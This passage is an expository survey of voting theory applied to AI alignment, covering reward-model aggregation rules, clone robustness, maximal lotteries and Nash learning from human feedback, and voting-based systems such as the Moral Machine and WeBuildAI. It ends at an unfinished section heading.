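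The drawback of majority labels is that Copeland's rule ignores the sizes of the majorities. In the earlier twelve-person cycle, a model trained on these labels gives all three options the same reward. Fitting the actual vote shares at least puts a and c above b.

The claim about standard RLHF depends on a condition that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) summarises as a single evaluator for each comparison. With one evaluator, the share is automatically 0 or 1. The claim is consistent with the Borda theorem, which predicts Copeland's rule for such data because a Borda count of all-or-nothing votes is a count of contests won.

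However, a majority of one person may not reflect the majority of the population. Suppose the developers send each of the three pairs to one of the five people, chosen at random each time. There is a 60% chance that the label favours A over B, a 60% chance that it favours A over C, and B always beats C. The possible results are:

| Labels | Probability | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B and C | 36% | A |
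| B beats A | 40% | B |
| A beats B, C beats A | 24% | Three-way tie |

The model is Condorcet-consistent with respect to its labels, but it puts the five people's own Condorcet winner alone in first place only 36% of the time.

Collecting more data of this kind would not necessarily help. There might be thousands of slightly different pairs, each comparing an answer like A with an answer like B and each judged by one person. A reward model that scores similar wordings alike can't fit every label separately, so it would have to fit their average, which is close to 60% for A. This would bring back the Borda count. Whether a real system is closer to Borda or to Copeland therefore depends on how developers label the data and how much the model generalises between similar answers.

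### Near-identical answers

Language models often produce clones, and these can change the winner of a Borda count. Suppose the developers add three paraphrases of B to the five-person example, and people split evenly between any two versions of B. B now gets 0.4 of the vote against A, 0.5 against each paraphrase and all of it against C, so its average falls from 0.7 to 0.58 (2.9 ÷ 5). A gets 0.6 against every rival, so its average stays at 0.6 and it moves into first place. The fitted rewards are about 2.50 for A, 2.43 for each version of B and 0 for C.

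Nobody's preferences have changed. The paraphrases happen to help the Condorcet winner here, but three paraphrases of C would have the opposite effect, raising B's average to 0.88 and leaving A's at 0.6. In general, adding copies of an answer moves every other answer's average towards its head-to-head result against the copied answer. A developer, or somebody who supplies part of the data, could change the winner just by choosing which answers to repeat.

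Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define a property that would prevent this. A near-copy of an answer should get almost the same reward as the original, and adding it should barely change any other reward. They prove that standard reward learning lacks this property and propose a weighted loss that has it.

The weights depend on where the answers lie in a space where similar answers are close together. An answer's weight, w(x), is the probability that it is the answer in the dataset nearest to a random point in the space, so answers in a crowded region share that region's weight. The new loss multiplies each pair's contribution by both answers' weights, w(x) × w(y), and multiplies the penalty on each answer's reward by that answer's weight.

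In the example, suppose A, C and the group of four Bs each take up a third of the space, so each version of B has a weight of 1/12. If an answer's contest with itself counts as a draw, the weighted average is 0.57 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.30 for C. These are the same averages as without the paraphrases, and B is back in first place. The method makes the Borda count resistant to clones but doesn't make it a Condorcet method.

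The weights also give the developers a new way to affect the result. If the versions of B took up 80% of the space and A and C 10% each, the weighted averages would be 0.59 for A and 0.54 for B, so A would win. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen space of possible answers, measure of distance and embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents an answer's content. The proof assumes that people's preferences change gradually with distance in the embedding. An embedding that placed "take two tablets" next to "take twelve tablets" would break this assumption.

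Procaccia and colleagues also ran a test with language models as the annotators. They added clones to one of two otherwise similar datasets, and the clones affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted one. The result supports the theorem, but the test used answers to only one prompt and did not include disagreement among people.

### How a reward model can overrule everyone

If everyone prefers one answer to another, the Borda count ranks the preferred answer higher, but a reward model with a limited number of parameters may not. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge and colleagues prove that this failure can occur in linear reward models, which compute an answer's reward as a weighted sum of its features.

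A simplified version of their counterexample has two features and the following three answers:

| Answer | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |

Three of five people like answers with a high total of the two features, so they rank X over Y over Z. The other two care only about keeping the first feature low, so they rank Z over Y over X. The best-fitting model gives the first feature a weight of about 0.27 and the second a weight of 0.

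Each answer now gets a near-copy. Every copy scores 0.01 lower than its original on the first feature, and the copy of Z also scores 0.02 higher on the second. All five people prefer the copy of Z to Z itself, the three because its total is higher and the two because its first feature is lower. But the best-fitting weights are now about 0.26 on the first feature and 0.02 on the second, so the copy's reward is about 0.002 lower than Z's.

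A model that could set each reward separately would put the copy above Z. The linear model could do so only by changing its weights, which would also change its predictions about X and Y. This would improve the fit on one comparison where the answers hardly differ, but worsen it on the many where they differ a lot. The reversal is tiny, but stronger training towards the reward would magnify it.

The theorem covers a broad family of convex loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss. Ge and colleagues also prove that switching to majority labels doesn't solve the problem for linear models, because every rule that depends only on which option wins each contest violates unanimity for some set of preferences. They construct a rule based on Copeland's that satisfies unanimity and agrees with the majorities whenever these form a ranking the model can represent. But this rule builds a ranking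 step by step instead of minimising a loss, so it doesn't fit easily into the way developers train reward models.

Using a more flexible model doesn't remove the problem in general, as Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on its parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for transformers, the architecture behind language models. Their counterexamples get larger as the model does. For polynomials of degree d, they use d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is 112 for degree 10. They prove that some dataset makes unanimity fail for each fixed degree or width, but they don't establish how often real data do.

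Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the voters. Unanimity then matters more in practice, because three principles will often agree on a comparison when thousands of annotators would not. If unanimity failed, the model would rank an answer above one that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful.

Hollender and Kraiczy also look for a remedy in the data. Each comparison corresponds to an arrow from one answer's features to the other's. Long arrows, and directions in which many arrows point, influence the fit most. For linear models, they prove that unanimity holds if the arrows have equal lengths and point equally in all directions. Rescaling easily makes the lengths equal, but covering all directions evenly may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones, and no real dataset covers them perfectly.

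Even under these ideal conditions, the fitted model can fail to follow the majority. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that a model should always follow it. If 51% of votes favour one direction and 49% another, strict majority rule would follow the 51% completely, and a small shift in opinion would reverse the result. Many people would prefer a direction between the two.

### Richer descriptions of answers

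Dong and colleagues examine what happens as the features describe answers in more detail. They split a reward model's avoidable error into "embedding loss" and "agreement cost". Embedding loss arises because the features don't distinguish between answers that people tell apart. Agreement cost arises because no set of rewards can match the preferences that remain visible through the features, for example when majorities form a cycle.

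In their example, two thirds of people prefer answer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. To match these shares, the reward for the preferred answer in each pair would have to be 0.69 higher than the reward for the other. The three differences would then add up to 2.08, but reward differences around a cycle always add up to 0. The model fits best when it gives all three answers the same reward and so predicts 50% for every pair.

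Now suppose the features don't distinguish answer 1 from answer 3. Together they average exactly half the vote against answer 2. The cycle is no longer visible, but the model still predicts 50% for every pair. The total error is therefore the same as with the detailed features, but all of it is now embedding loss instead of agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data and on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As the number of features grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number. They conclude that features with an intermediate level of detail can be better than very coarse or very detailed ones.

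That conclusion needs some care, because a model with more features can always ignore the extra ones. With unlimited data and a free choice of rewards, adding features therefore can't increase the lowest achievable error. If the total error does rise, the cause must be a restriction on the rewards or a difficulty in fitting them. It is safer to conclude that better features can't remove an error caused by cyclic preferences. One response is to train directly on pairwise preferences, without a reward model.

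### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects annotators' picks but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they received. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer. It predicts the chance that someone prefers x to y as

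Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(s(x)² + s(y)²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. In another version, called categorical, the model assigns probabilities to a fixed list of evenly spaced scores. A wide range indicates that people, or criteria, disagree about the answer.

They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The models trained on both halves were not given labels showing which criterion applied. The test then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a chatbot. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of comparisons on harmless prompts in which it gave the higher score to the answer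 annotators judged more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

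The cautious versions rank answers by the 1st percentile of each answer's range of scores instead of by the average. A harmful but helpful answer has a wide range, so its cautious score is low. The cautious categorical model roughly halved the standard model's jailbreak rate, but its helpfulness accuracy was two percentage points lower. The improvement on jailbreaks comes entirely from the cautious scoring, since without it both new methods did worse than the standard model.

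The method also detected the conflict in the combined data. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers rather than from hidden context. In the mean-and-variance version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. In the categorical version, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because 0.53 indicates mixed data in one version and a single criterion in the other, developers could compare datasets only within the same version.

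The experiment tested reward models, not chatbots trained on them, and the disagreement was between two criteria rather than between people. If the disagreement were between people, ranking answers by the 1st percentile of their scores would come close to judging each answer by the person who likes it least. This would give a small minority something like a veto, which is good for avoiding dangerous answers but questionable for matters of taste. The model also treats the scores of two answers as independent, although the same person judges both. It can therefore detect that an answer is divisive, but not whether the same people dislike two different answers.

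## Randomising over answers when majorities cycle

Developers who train a system directly on pairwise preferences, without a reward model, still need a rule for when every answer loses to some other answer. Under one such rule, maximal lotteries, the system picks an answer at random, using probabilities that no other answer or lottery can beat on average in head-to-head majority votes.

### Optimal play in a game of majorities

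Imagine a game in which two players each name an option in secret. The player whose option more people prefer wins points equal to the majority's lead, and the other loses the same number. In the twelve-person cycle, the leads are 6 for a over b, 4 for c over a and 2 for b over c. As in rock-paper-scissors, a player who always names the same option will lose to an opponent who notices.

Write m(x, y) for the number of people who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A lottery gives each option x a probability p(x), and it is maximal if, for every option y,

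sum over options x of p(x) × m(x, y) ≥ 0.

The lottery therefore at least ties, on average, with every option, and so with every other lottery. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a lottery always exists. Germain Kreweras proposed using it for voting in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed the idea in 1984.

Brandt (2022), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, uses the same twelve people and gives their maximal lottery as a with probability 1/6, b with 1/3 and c with 1/2. It ties with every option:

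| Rival | When the lottery picks a | When it picks b | When it picks c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1/3 × (−6) = −2 | 1/2 × 4 = 2 | 0 |
| b | 1/6 × 6 = 1 | 0 | 1/2 × (−2) = −1 | 0 |
| c | 1/6 × (−4) = −2/3 | 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

In a cycle of three options, each option's probability is proportional to the lead in the contest between the other two. Here the lead is 2 in the contest without a, 4 in the contest without b and 6 in the contest without c, which add up to 12.

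If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it. Any lottery that sometimes picks another option loses to the Condorcet winner on average, because it ties when it picks the winner and loses otherwise. In the five-person example, the maximal lottery therefore always picks A. The maximal lottery is unique whenever an odd number of people rank the options without ties.

When majorities cycle, the lottery's probabilities don't measure popularity. Option b is twice as likely as a, although nine of the twelve people prefer a to b and more people rank a first than b. Option b gets this much weight because it beats c, the option that the lottery picks most often. This weighting makes sense as a strategy in a game, but it would be hard to explain to the nine people who prefer a to b.

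### Paradoxes that the lottery avoids

Brandt (2019), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, compares voting rules on a list of paradoxes that Felsenthal compiled. The table shows five of them:

| Paradox | Borda count | Schulze's method | Maximal lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner loses | Yes | No | No |
| An option that most voters rank first loses | Yes | No | No |
| Two groups agree on a result but get a different one together | No | Yes | No |
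| A voter would do better by staying at home | No | Yes | No |
| Removing losing options changes the result | Yes | Yes | No |

Consistency requires that if two groups separately choose the same outcome, they also choose it together. The earlier nine-person example shows why deterministic Condorcet methods fail this requirement. B wins among three of the nine. The other six form a cycle, from which a deterministic method has to choose one option, and because the cycle is symmetrical, we can call that option B. But A is the Condorcet winner among all nine, so the method has to choose A for the combined group.

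Maximal lotteries avoid this because choosing B with certainty is not a maximal lottery for the six people, who prefer A to B by 4 to 2. In general, when two groups vote together, their majority leads add up, so a lottery that at least breaks even against every option in each group also does so in the combined group.

Moulin proved that deterministic Condorcet methods also violate participation, which requires that voting never give a person a worse result than staying at home. The reason is similar. When there is a cycle, these methods must choose one of its options. Extra voters who like that option can then change the majority result between two others, making one of them a Condorcet winner that these voters like less.

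Suppose the maximal lottery is p without a certain voter and q with them. Since p is maximal for the other voters, their votes don't favour q over p. Since q is maximal for everyone, all the votes together don't favour p over q. The extra voter's ranking therefore can't favour p over q, so an option drawn from q is at least as likely to be better for them than one drawn from p as to be worse.

This guarantee is limited because it ignores how much better or worse one option is than another. If a thirteenth person who ranks a over b over c joins the twelve, the probabilities become 3/13 for a, 3/13 for b and 7/13 for c. Their vote raises the chance of their last choice from 50% to 54%. By the lottery's own standard they are no worse off, because a draw from the new lottery is as likely to be better for them as worse. But if a is worth 1 to them, b 0.9 and c 0, their expected utility falls from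 0.47 to 0.44.

Maximal lotteries avoid Arrow's impossibility result, rather than refuting it, by giving up his requirement of a consistent collective ranking, which an agent may still need for other decisions. Brandt applies versions of Arrow's Pareto and independence conditions to preferences over lotteries and treats all voters alike. He assumes that people prefer whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give them the better outcome. With five or more options and a sufficiently rich range of preferences, only one way of comparing lotteries collectively meets these conditions. It favours p over q if a randomly selected person is more likely to prefer p's outcome to q's than the reverse. These collective preferences can still form a cycle, but there is always a lottery that no other beats. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* calls maximal lotteries the only probabilistic voting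 system that gets around Arrow's theorem.

### What randomising costs

The political scientist William Riker and the economist Roger Myerson objected that a random outcome depends on something other than the voters' preferences. In *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, Rivest and Shen reject this objection and fault deterministic rules instead. Whenever a deterministic rule picks an option from a majority cycle, another rule could pick one that most voters prefer, but no rule can beat a maximal lottery in this way on average. The argument is correct, but it assumes that voting rules should be compared by their average majority leads, which is the standard a maximal lottery optimises by definition.

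The improvement is also small in Rivest and Shen's own simulation. They generated 10,000 elections with five candidates and 100 voters each, placing everyone at random on a sphere and having voters prefer nearer candidates. Across all the elections, voters preferred the lottery's winner to Schulze's by a net 76 votes, less than one hundredth of a vote per election, and to the Borda count's by a net 2,522 votes. A deterministic variant, which always elects the option with the highest probability in the lottery, did about as well. For the twelve people, that variant would choose c, as ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny do.

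People can also gain from misreporting their preferences under maximal lotteries. Suppose fourteen people vote: five rank a over b over c, three rank b over c over a, and six rank c over a over b. The lottery picks a with probability 1/7, b with probability 2/7 and c with probability 4/7. If one of the first five pretends to prefer b to a, the probabilities become 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. This makes c, the person's last choice, less likely and both a and b more likely. Lowering a on a ballot has raised its probability, so the rule is not monotonic either. According to Rivest and Shen, Allan Gibbard proved that under certain natural conditions the only strategyproof method is to pick one voter at random and follow that person's ballot.

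Whether these drawbacks matter depends on the question. A chatbot that gives different people different answers about how to word an apology does little harm. But if the twelve people are judging which of three drug doses is safest, there is a right answer, and a third of the time the system recommends b, which all the Condorcet methods rank last.

### Voting on the lotteries themselves

Because a maximal lottery uses only rankings, it can miss a compromise that everybody prefers. Suppose each of three people values funding their own project at 1, funding nothing at 0.1 and funding either of the other two projects at 0. Funding nothing beats each project by 2 to 1, so it is the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty. Yet all three people would rather draw lots among the projects, which gives each of them an expected value of 1/3.

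Garrabrant proposes treating lotteries as candidates and having people vote between them by expected utility. A maximal lottery-lottery is a probability distribution over lotteries that no other such distribution beats on average in a majority vote. But he could not prove that one always exists. The usual proof doesn't apply because there are infinitely many candidates and a tiny change in a lottery can switch a person's vote.

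A later existence proof changes the definition to compare lotteries by the geometric mean of people's expected utilities instead of by majorities. This amounts to the Nash bargaining solution, which was already known to exist and can go against a majority's shared favourite. The proof doesn't settle whether the improved form of majority rule Garrabrant wanted exists.

### Nash learning from human feedback

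Rémi Munos and colleagues applied the game of majorities to whole language models in 2023, under the name Nash learning from human feedback. The players are now policies. Write P(π beats π′) for the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer from policy π to an answer from policy π′, averaged over requests. The method looks for the policy π that makes

the minimum over all rivals π′ of P(π beats π′)

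as high as possible. For one request with a finite list of answers, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the solution is the maximal lottery. The proof counts a person who is indifferent between two answers as half a vote for each. Data in which indifferent annotators pick at random will do this automatically, but data in which they tend to pick the first answer shown will not.

Linear programming can compute the exact probabilities for a short list of answers, but a language model has far too many possible answers for that. Developers use self-play instead. The system generates answers, a preference model predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and training makes the system more likely to produce answers that beat its own current or earlier ones. Unlike a reward model, a preference model takes both answers as input together, so it can predict that people prefer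 a to b, b to c and c to a.

Brandt describes a simple voting process that shows how repeated comparisons can lead to a maximal lottery:

1. Fill an urn with balls, each labelled with an option.
2. A randomly selected voter draws two balls and picks the option they prefer, which wins the round.
3. The voter relabels the other ball to match and puts both back.
4. Occasionally, someone gives a randomly drawn ball a random label.

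With enough balls and rare enough random relabelling, the share of rounds that each option wins settles close to a maximal lottery. Brandt ran the process with 50,000 balls, twelve voters and four options. Three of the options formed a cycle, and the fourth lost to all the others. Over ten million rounds, the shares of balls stayed near the maximal lottery's 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. Nobody had to submit a full ranking or calculate a majority. Self-play with a language model is harder, because changing the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others.

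As in RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, typically the system before this stage of training. Halpern and colleagues write the regularised payoff as

P(π beats π′) − τ × (drift of π) + τ × (drift of π′),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty and drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With the penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equally often in the five-person example. With τ = 0.1, the equilibrium gives A 64% of the time, B 31% and C 5%. With τ = 0.01, it gives A more than 99.9% of the time. Weakening the penalty therefore moves the system towards the Condorcet winner, while in standard RLHF it moved the system towards the Borda winner, B.

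### A test with three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* reports experiments on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The prompt always asked for a favourite colour from red, blue and green. For each experiment, the researchers generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly choosing two colours and one member of an invented population. They trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF and another with a self-play method that approximates a maximal lottery.

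| Population | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Three people: blue, red, green. Two people: red, green, blue | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same five people, without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Three people in a symmetrical cycle | Always one colour, green in this run | Each colour about 33% of the time |

The first population is the five-person example with colours in place of letters, so red is the Borda winner and blue is the Condorcet winner. The results match the theory, but the experiment uses a single prompt with three one-word answers, so it tests the theorem rather than a useful chatbot. It does not show that self-play finds the equilibrium when answers are long and the preference model makes mistakes.

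The second experiment also supports a narrower claim than the one it was meant to test. The lottery never picks green, so removing green has no effect. But adding an option that creates a cycle can change the odds between the existing options. If the twelve people choose only between a and b, the lottery always picks a, but adding c makes b twice as likely as a. Maximal lotteries are therefore independent of options that they never pick, but not of every third option.

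Nash learning doesn't generally preserve the spread of opinion. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the unpenalised solution gives that answer every time, and minority views appear only when there is a tie or a cycle. Halpern and colleagues note that adding an exact clone of an answer leaves the lottery unaffected, but adding an approximate clone can change it, however close the two are. For example, if 50.1% of people prefer a reworded version of the Condorcet winner to the original, and the new version also beats everything else, it gets all the probability. This is harmless when the two versions are equivalent, but it makes the system's answers less varied.

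Developers who want to follow majorities can also keep scores and change the loss. In *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025) add up σ((r(y) − r(x)) ÷ τ) over all votes for x over y, where r is an option's score, σ is the logistic function and τ now sets how sharply the loss rises. The sum is a smooth approximation to the number of votes that the scores contradict. They prove that a Condorcet winner gets the highest allowed score at the lowest possible loss, because raising its score reduces the loss from votes for it by more than it increases the loss from votes against it. But the loss can have several low points, and training may stop at the wrong one. The method was tested on 12,680 sets of rankings, mostly with elections and sports in mind rather than language models. When a Condorcet winner existed, the method ranked it first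 in 92% to 100% of cases in every size group up to 500 options, and in 56% of cases above 500. When there is a cycle, the method approximates Kemeny's rule, so it still overrules a majority.

### How much welfare a voting rule can lose

The case made so far for Nash learning depends on accepting majority rule. Researchers can also judge Nash learning by average utility, even though its inputs don't include utilities. Distortion measures how badly a rule can do by this standard. Many different sets of utilities could have produced the observed votes. For each set, researchers divide the highest average utility that any policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy the rule chose. The distortion is the largest of these ratios. A distortion of 3 means that the best policy could have up to three times the average utility of the chosen one.

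Halpern and colleagues report bounds that Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved for people whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and who choose between answers x and y with some randomness:

probability of picking x = σ(η × (utility of x − utility of y)).

A higher η means more consistent choices. With η = 10, someone for whom x is better by 0.1 picks it 73% of the time. The bounds below are for large η and ignore the penalty for drift:

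| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Standard RLHF, three or more answers | At least about η, and at most a constant times η² |
| Nash learning | At most about η/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison from each annotator | At least about η/2 |

Nash learning therefore has close to the best worst case of any method that receives one comparison from each annotator. The guarantee still holds with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, provided that Nash learning's policy is measured against the best policy that stays at least as close to that model.

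A distortion of η/2 is still large. Suppose η is 10 and there are two answers, x and y. For 5% of people, x is worth 0 and y is worth 1. For the other 95%, x is worth 0.011 and y is worth 0. The 95% barely care, so they pick x only 52.7% of the time, while the 5% almost always pick y. Overall, x gets 50.1% of the picks, so Nash learning always gives x. The average utility is then about 0.01. Always giving y would achieve 0.05, nearly five times as much.

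The bounds also assume that people choose less consistently when less is at stake, which links vote shares to strength of preference. If the 95% picked x every time, however little they cared, the loss could be arbitrarily large. People may well answer this way when the difference is trivial but obvious, such as a spelling mistake.

Collecting more information from each annotator may help more than changing the rule, since one comparison per person can't separate indifference from disagreement. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that, under some conditions on how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of voter in the population. Developers could then optimise whichever measure of welfare they wanted.

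### How often majorities cycle

Where majorities don't cycle, maximal lotteries choose the same option as every other Condorcet method, so the case for randomising depends on how common cycles are. One simple model makes them almost certain. Suppose each person's ranking is equally likely to be any possible order, independently of everyone else's. For three people and three options there are 216 combinations of rankings, and 12 of them produce a cycle, or 1 in 18. Now divide a longer list of answers into separate groups of three. In this model the order within one group tells us nothing about the order within another. With 300 answers there are 100 groups, and the chance that none of them contains a cycle is

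(17/18)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.3%.

The chance of avoiding cycles therefore shrinks exponentially as the number of answers grows, even with only three people.

This result covers cycles anywhere on the list, including among answers that a system would never give. A list can contain many cycles and still have a Condorcet winner. In the same model with very many voters, about 9% of cases with three options and about 18% with four have no Condorcet winner. This share keeps rising as options are added, but much more slowly than the chance of a cycle somewhere on the list.

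The model also assumes that people's preferences have nothing in common, unlike those of voters in real elections, where cycles seem to be rare. Annotators mostly agree that a fluent, correct answer is better than a garbled one, so cycles are more likely among the good answers. But if opinion about these is close to random, the majorities will be narrow. With 1,000 people, a typical majority in the random model is about 51.5% to 48.5%, so whichever answer a system picked, usually only a narrow majority would prefer any given alternative. Randomising matters most for cycles made of large majorities, like the 9 to 3 and 8 to 4 in the twelve-person example, which require people to disagree in a structured way.

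Ordinary preference data are poorly suited to finding such cycles. To tell a true majority of 7 to 5 from an even split, with the usual margin of two standard errors, a developer would need about 144 people to judge the same pair of answers, but many datasets have only one judgment per pair. Single judgments can also create cycles that the population doesn't have, as happened 24% of the time in the earlier example with five people. Counting cycles in raw labels would therefore exaggerate how common they are.

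## AI systems that aggregated people's judgments by a voting rule

To apply a voting rule, a developer has to know how people rank every option, but most preference datasets hold only a few comparisons from each person. Some researchers have predicted the missing votes by training a separate model on each person's comparisons and counting the model's predictions as that person's votes. Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, calls this approach virtual democracy. Other researchers have asked people to vote directly on short written statements.

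### A vote among 1.3 million models

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed. Each dilemma has two possible outcomes, which kill different groups of people or animals, and visitors choose the one they prefer. A session consists of 13 dilemmas. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Edmond Awad, one of the researchers behind the experiment, said its original purpose was purely descriptive. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used the data to build a system that chooses an outcome itself. They had 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, or about 14 each.

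They describe each outcome with 23 numbers. These record, for example, whether the people who die are passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many belong to each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. The system then works in three steps:

1. For each person, fit a list of weights, β. The person's utility for an outcome with features x is β·x plus random noise, and the chance that they prefer x to z is Φ(β·(x − z)), where Φ(t) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.
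2. Average everybody's weights.
3. In an emergency, choose the outcome with the highest utility under the averaged weights.

The averaging happens in advance because a car would have only a split second to decide, too little time to consult 1.3 million models. These steps use no voting rule, which Noothigattu and colleagues justify by proving that almost any reasonable rule would choose the same outcome from the averaged model.

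### Why the rules agree about an averaged voter

The theorem treats the averaged model as a whole electorate. Because of the noise, the model can rank the same options differently each time, and the theorem uses the probability of each ranking as the share of voters who hold it.

Option a swap-dominates option b if, for every ranking that places a above b, at least as many voters hold that ranking as hold the same ranking with a and b swapped. If a swap-dominates b, a voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking can't elect b without also electing a.

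To see why, suppose that b won and a did not. Some rankings with a above b have more holders than their mirror images. If the surplus holders switch to the mirror images, b only moves up and a only moves down, so b still wins and a still loses. But the result is the original profile with a and b exchanged, so a rule that treats options alike would have to elect a, which is a contradiction.

In the averaged model, every option's utility has independent noise of the same size, so each option swap-dominates every option with a lower average utility. The option with the highest average utility is therefore a winner under plurality, Borda and Copeland.

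Real electorates need not behave like this. In the earlier five-person example, three people rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. A does not swap-dominate B, because nobody holds the two people's ranking with A and B swapped (A over C over B). B does not swap-dominate A, because nobody holds the three people's ranking with A and B swapped (B over A over C). The rules can therefore disagree, and Condorcet methods elect A while the Borda count elects B. No choice of averaged weights could reproduce this profile, because the averaged model represents all disagreement as noise around one shared set of utilities. The rules agree because of how Noothigattu and colleagues summarise voters, whatever the voters prefer. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem would not apply if they summarised the voters as a mixture of several models.

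They also prove that on the averaged model, removing losing options never changes the winner under Borda or Copeland. The model avoids Arrow's theorem by limiting which preference profiles can occur. Black's median result depends on a similar limit, but it requires people's actual preferences to satisfy that limit, whereas the averaged model imposes it even when their preferences violate it.

Averaging the weights is itself an aggregation rule, which adds up people's utilities on a scale set by how consistently each person answers. Suppose one person's model prefers outcome x to outcome y 99% of the time, and two other people's models prefer y 80% of the time. The first person's utility gap is 2.33 and the others' are 0.84 each, so the average favours x, while a majority vote would choose y. The average therefore treats consistent answers as strong preferences, which they may not be. The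 scale is also unreliable with so few data. When the system fits 23 weights to 14 answers, some set of weights will often match every answer. Scaling those weights up then always improves the fit, so a person's influence depends on when the fitting stops or how the developers limit the weights' size.

Noothigattu and colleagues noticed a related problem in a kidney exchange system by Rachel Freedman and colleagues. The system learned weights for eight types of patient from 289 online workers and used the weights to break ties between possible sets of transplants. If people prefer a young patient to an otherwise identical old one 90% of the time, that doesn't mean treating the young patient is nine times as valuable.

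They also acknowledge that visitors may be poorly informed or answer hastily. They add that the features include gender and profession, which arguably should not decide who lives, and omit the probability and degree of harm, which arguably should matter.

### Food donations by Borda count

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, kept each person's model separate and had the models vote on every decision. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff allocated each donation by hand, often choosing the most convenient recipient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to places in greater need could mean longer drives.

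The voters were three employees, six donors, eight representatives of recipient organisations and six volunteers. Each of them compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, described by factors such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation. They could also write explicit rules that gave points for each factor. Those who continued saw example decisions based on their comparisons and on their rules, and chose the version that represented them better. Fifteen of the 23 completed every individual session over a year.

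When a donation arrives, each model ranks all possible recipients and the Borda count combines the rankings. A dispatcher sees the top recommendations, with their Borda scores and average rank in each group of participants, and makes the final decision.

Lee and colleagues chose Borda because it is simple and because earlier work by some of them showed that it tolerates errors in predicted preferences. They also mention that it is consistent when groups of voters are combined, which no Condorcet method is.

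Since the system does not average the models, the swap-dominance theorem does not apply and the choice of rule can matter. Suppose recipient A is nearest but in a well-off area, B is further away in the poorest area, and C is furthest away in a fairly poor area. If 14 models rank A over B over C and nine rank B over C over A, A is the Condorcet winner, but the system uses the Borda count and recommends B, by 32 points to 28. B is a compromise between distance and need, which was the charity's aim, but a majority of the models rank A first. The Borda count is also vulnerable to clones, and a city may have several similar food pantries in the same neighbourhood.

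In a test on past donations, the algorithm gave more to recipients in need than human dispatchers had, without reducing efficiency, which Lee and colleagues define by the distance food travels. Participants trusted the algorithm and considered it fair, but they had volunteered for the project and almost all were white. The people who eat the food did not take part, and staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests.

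### Group statements chosen by Schulze's method

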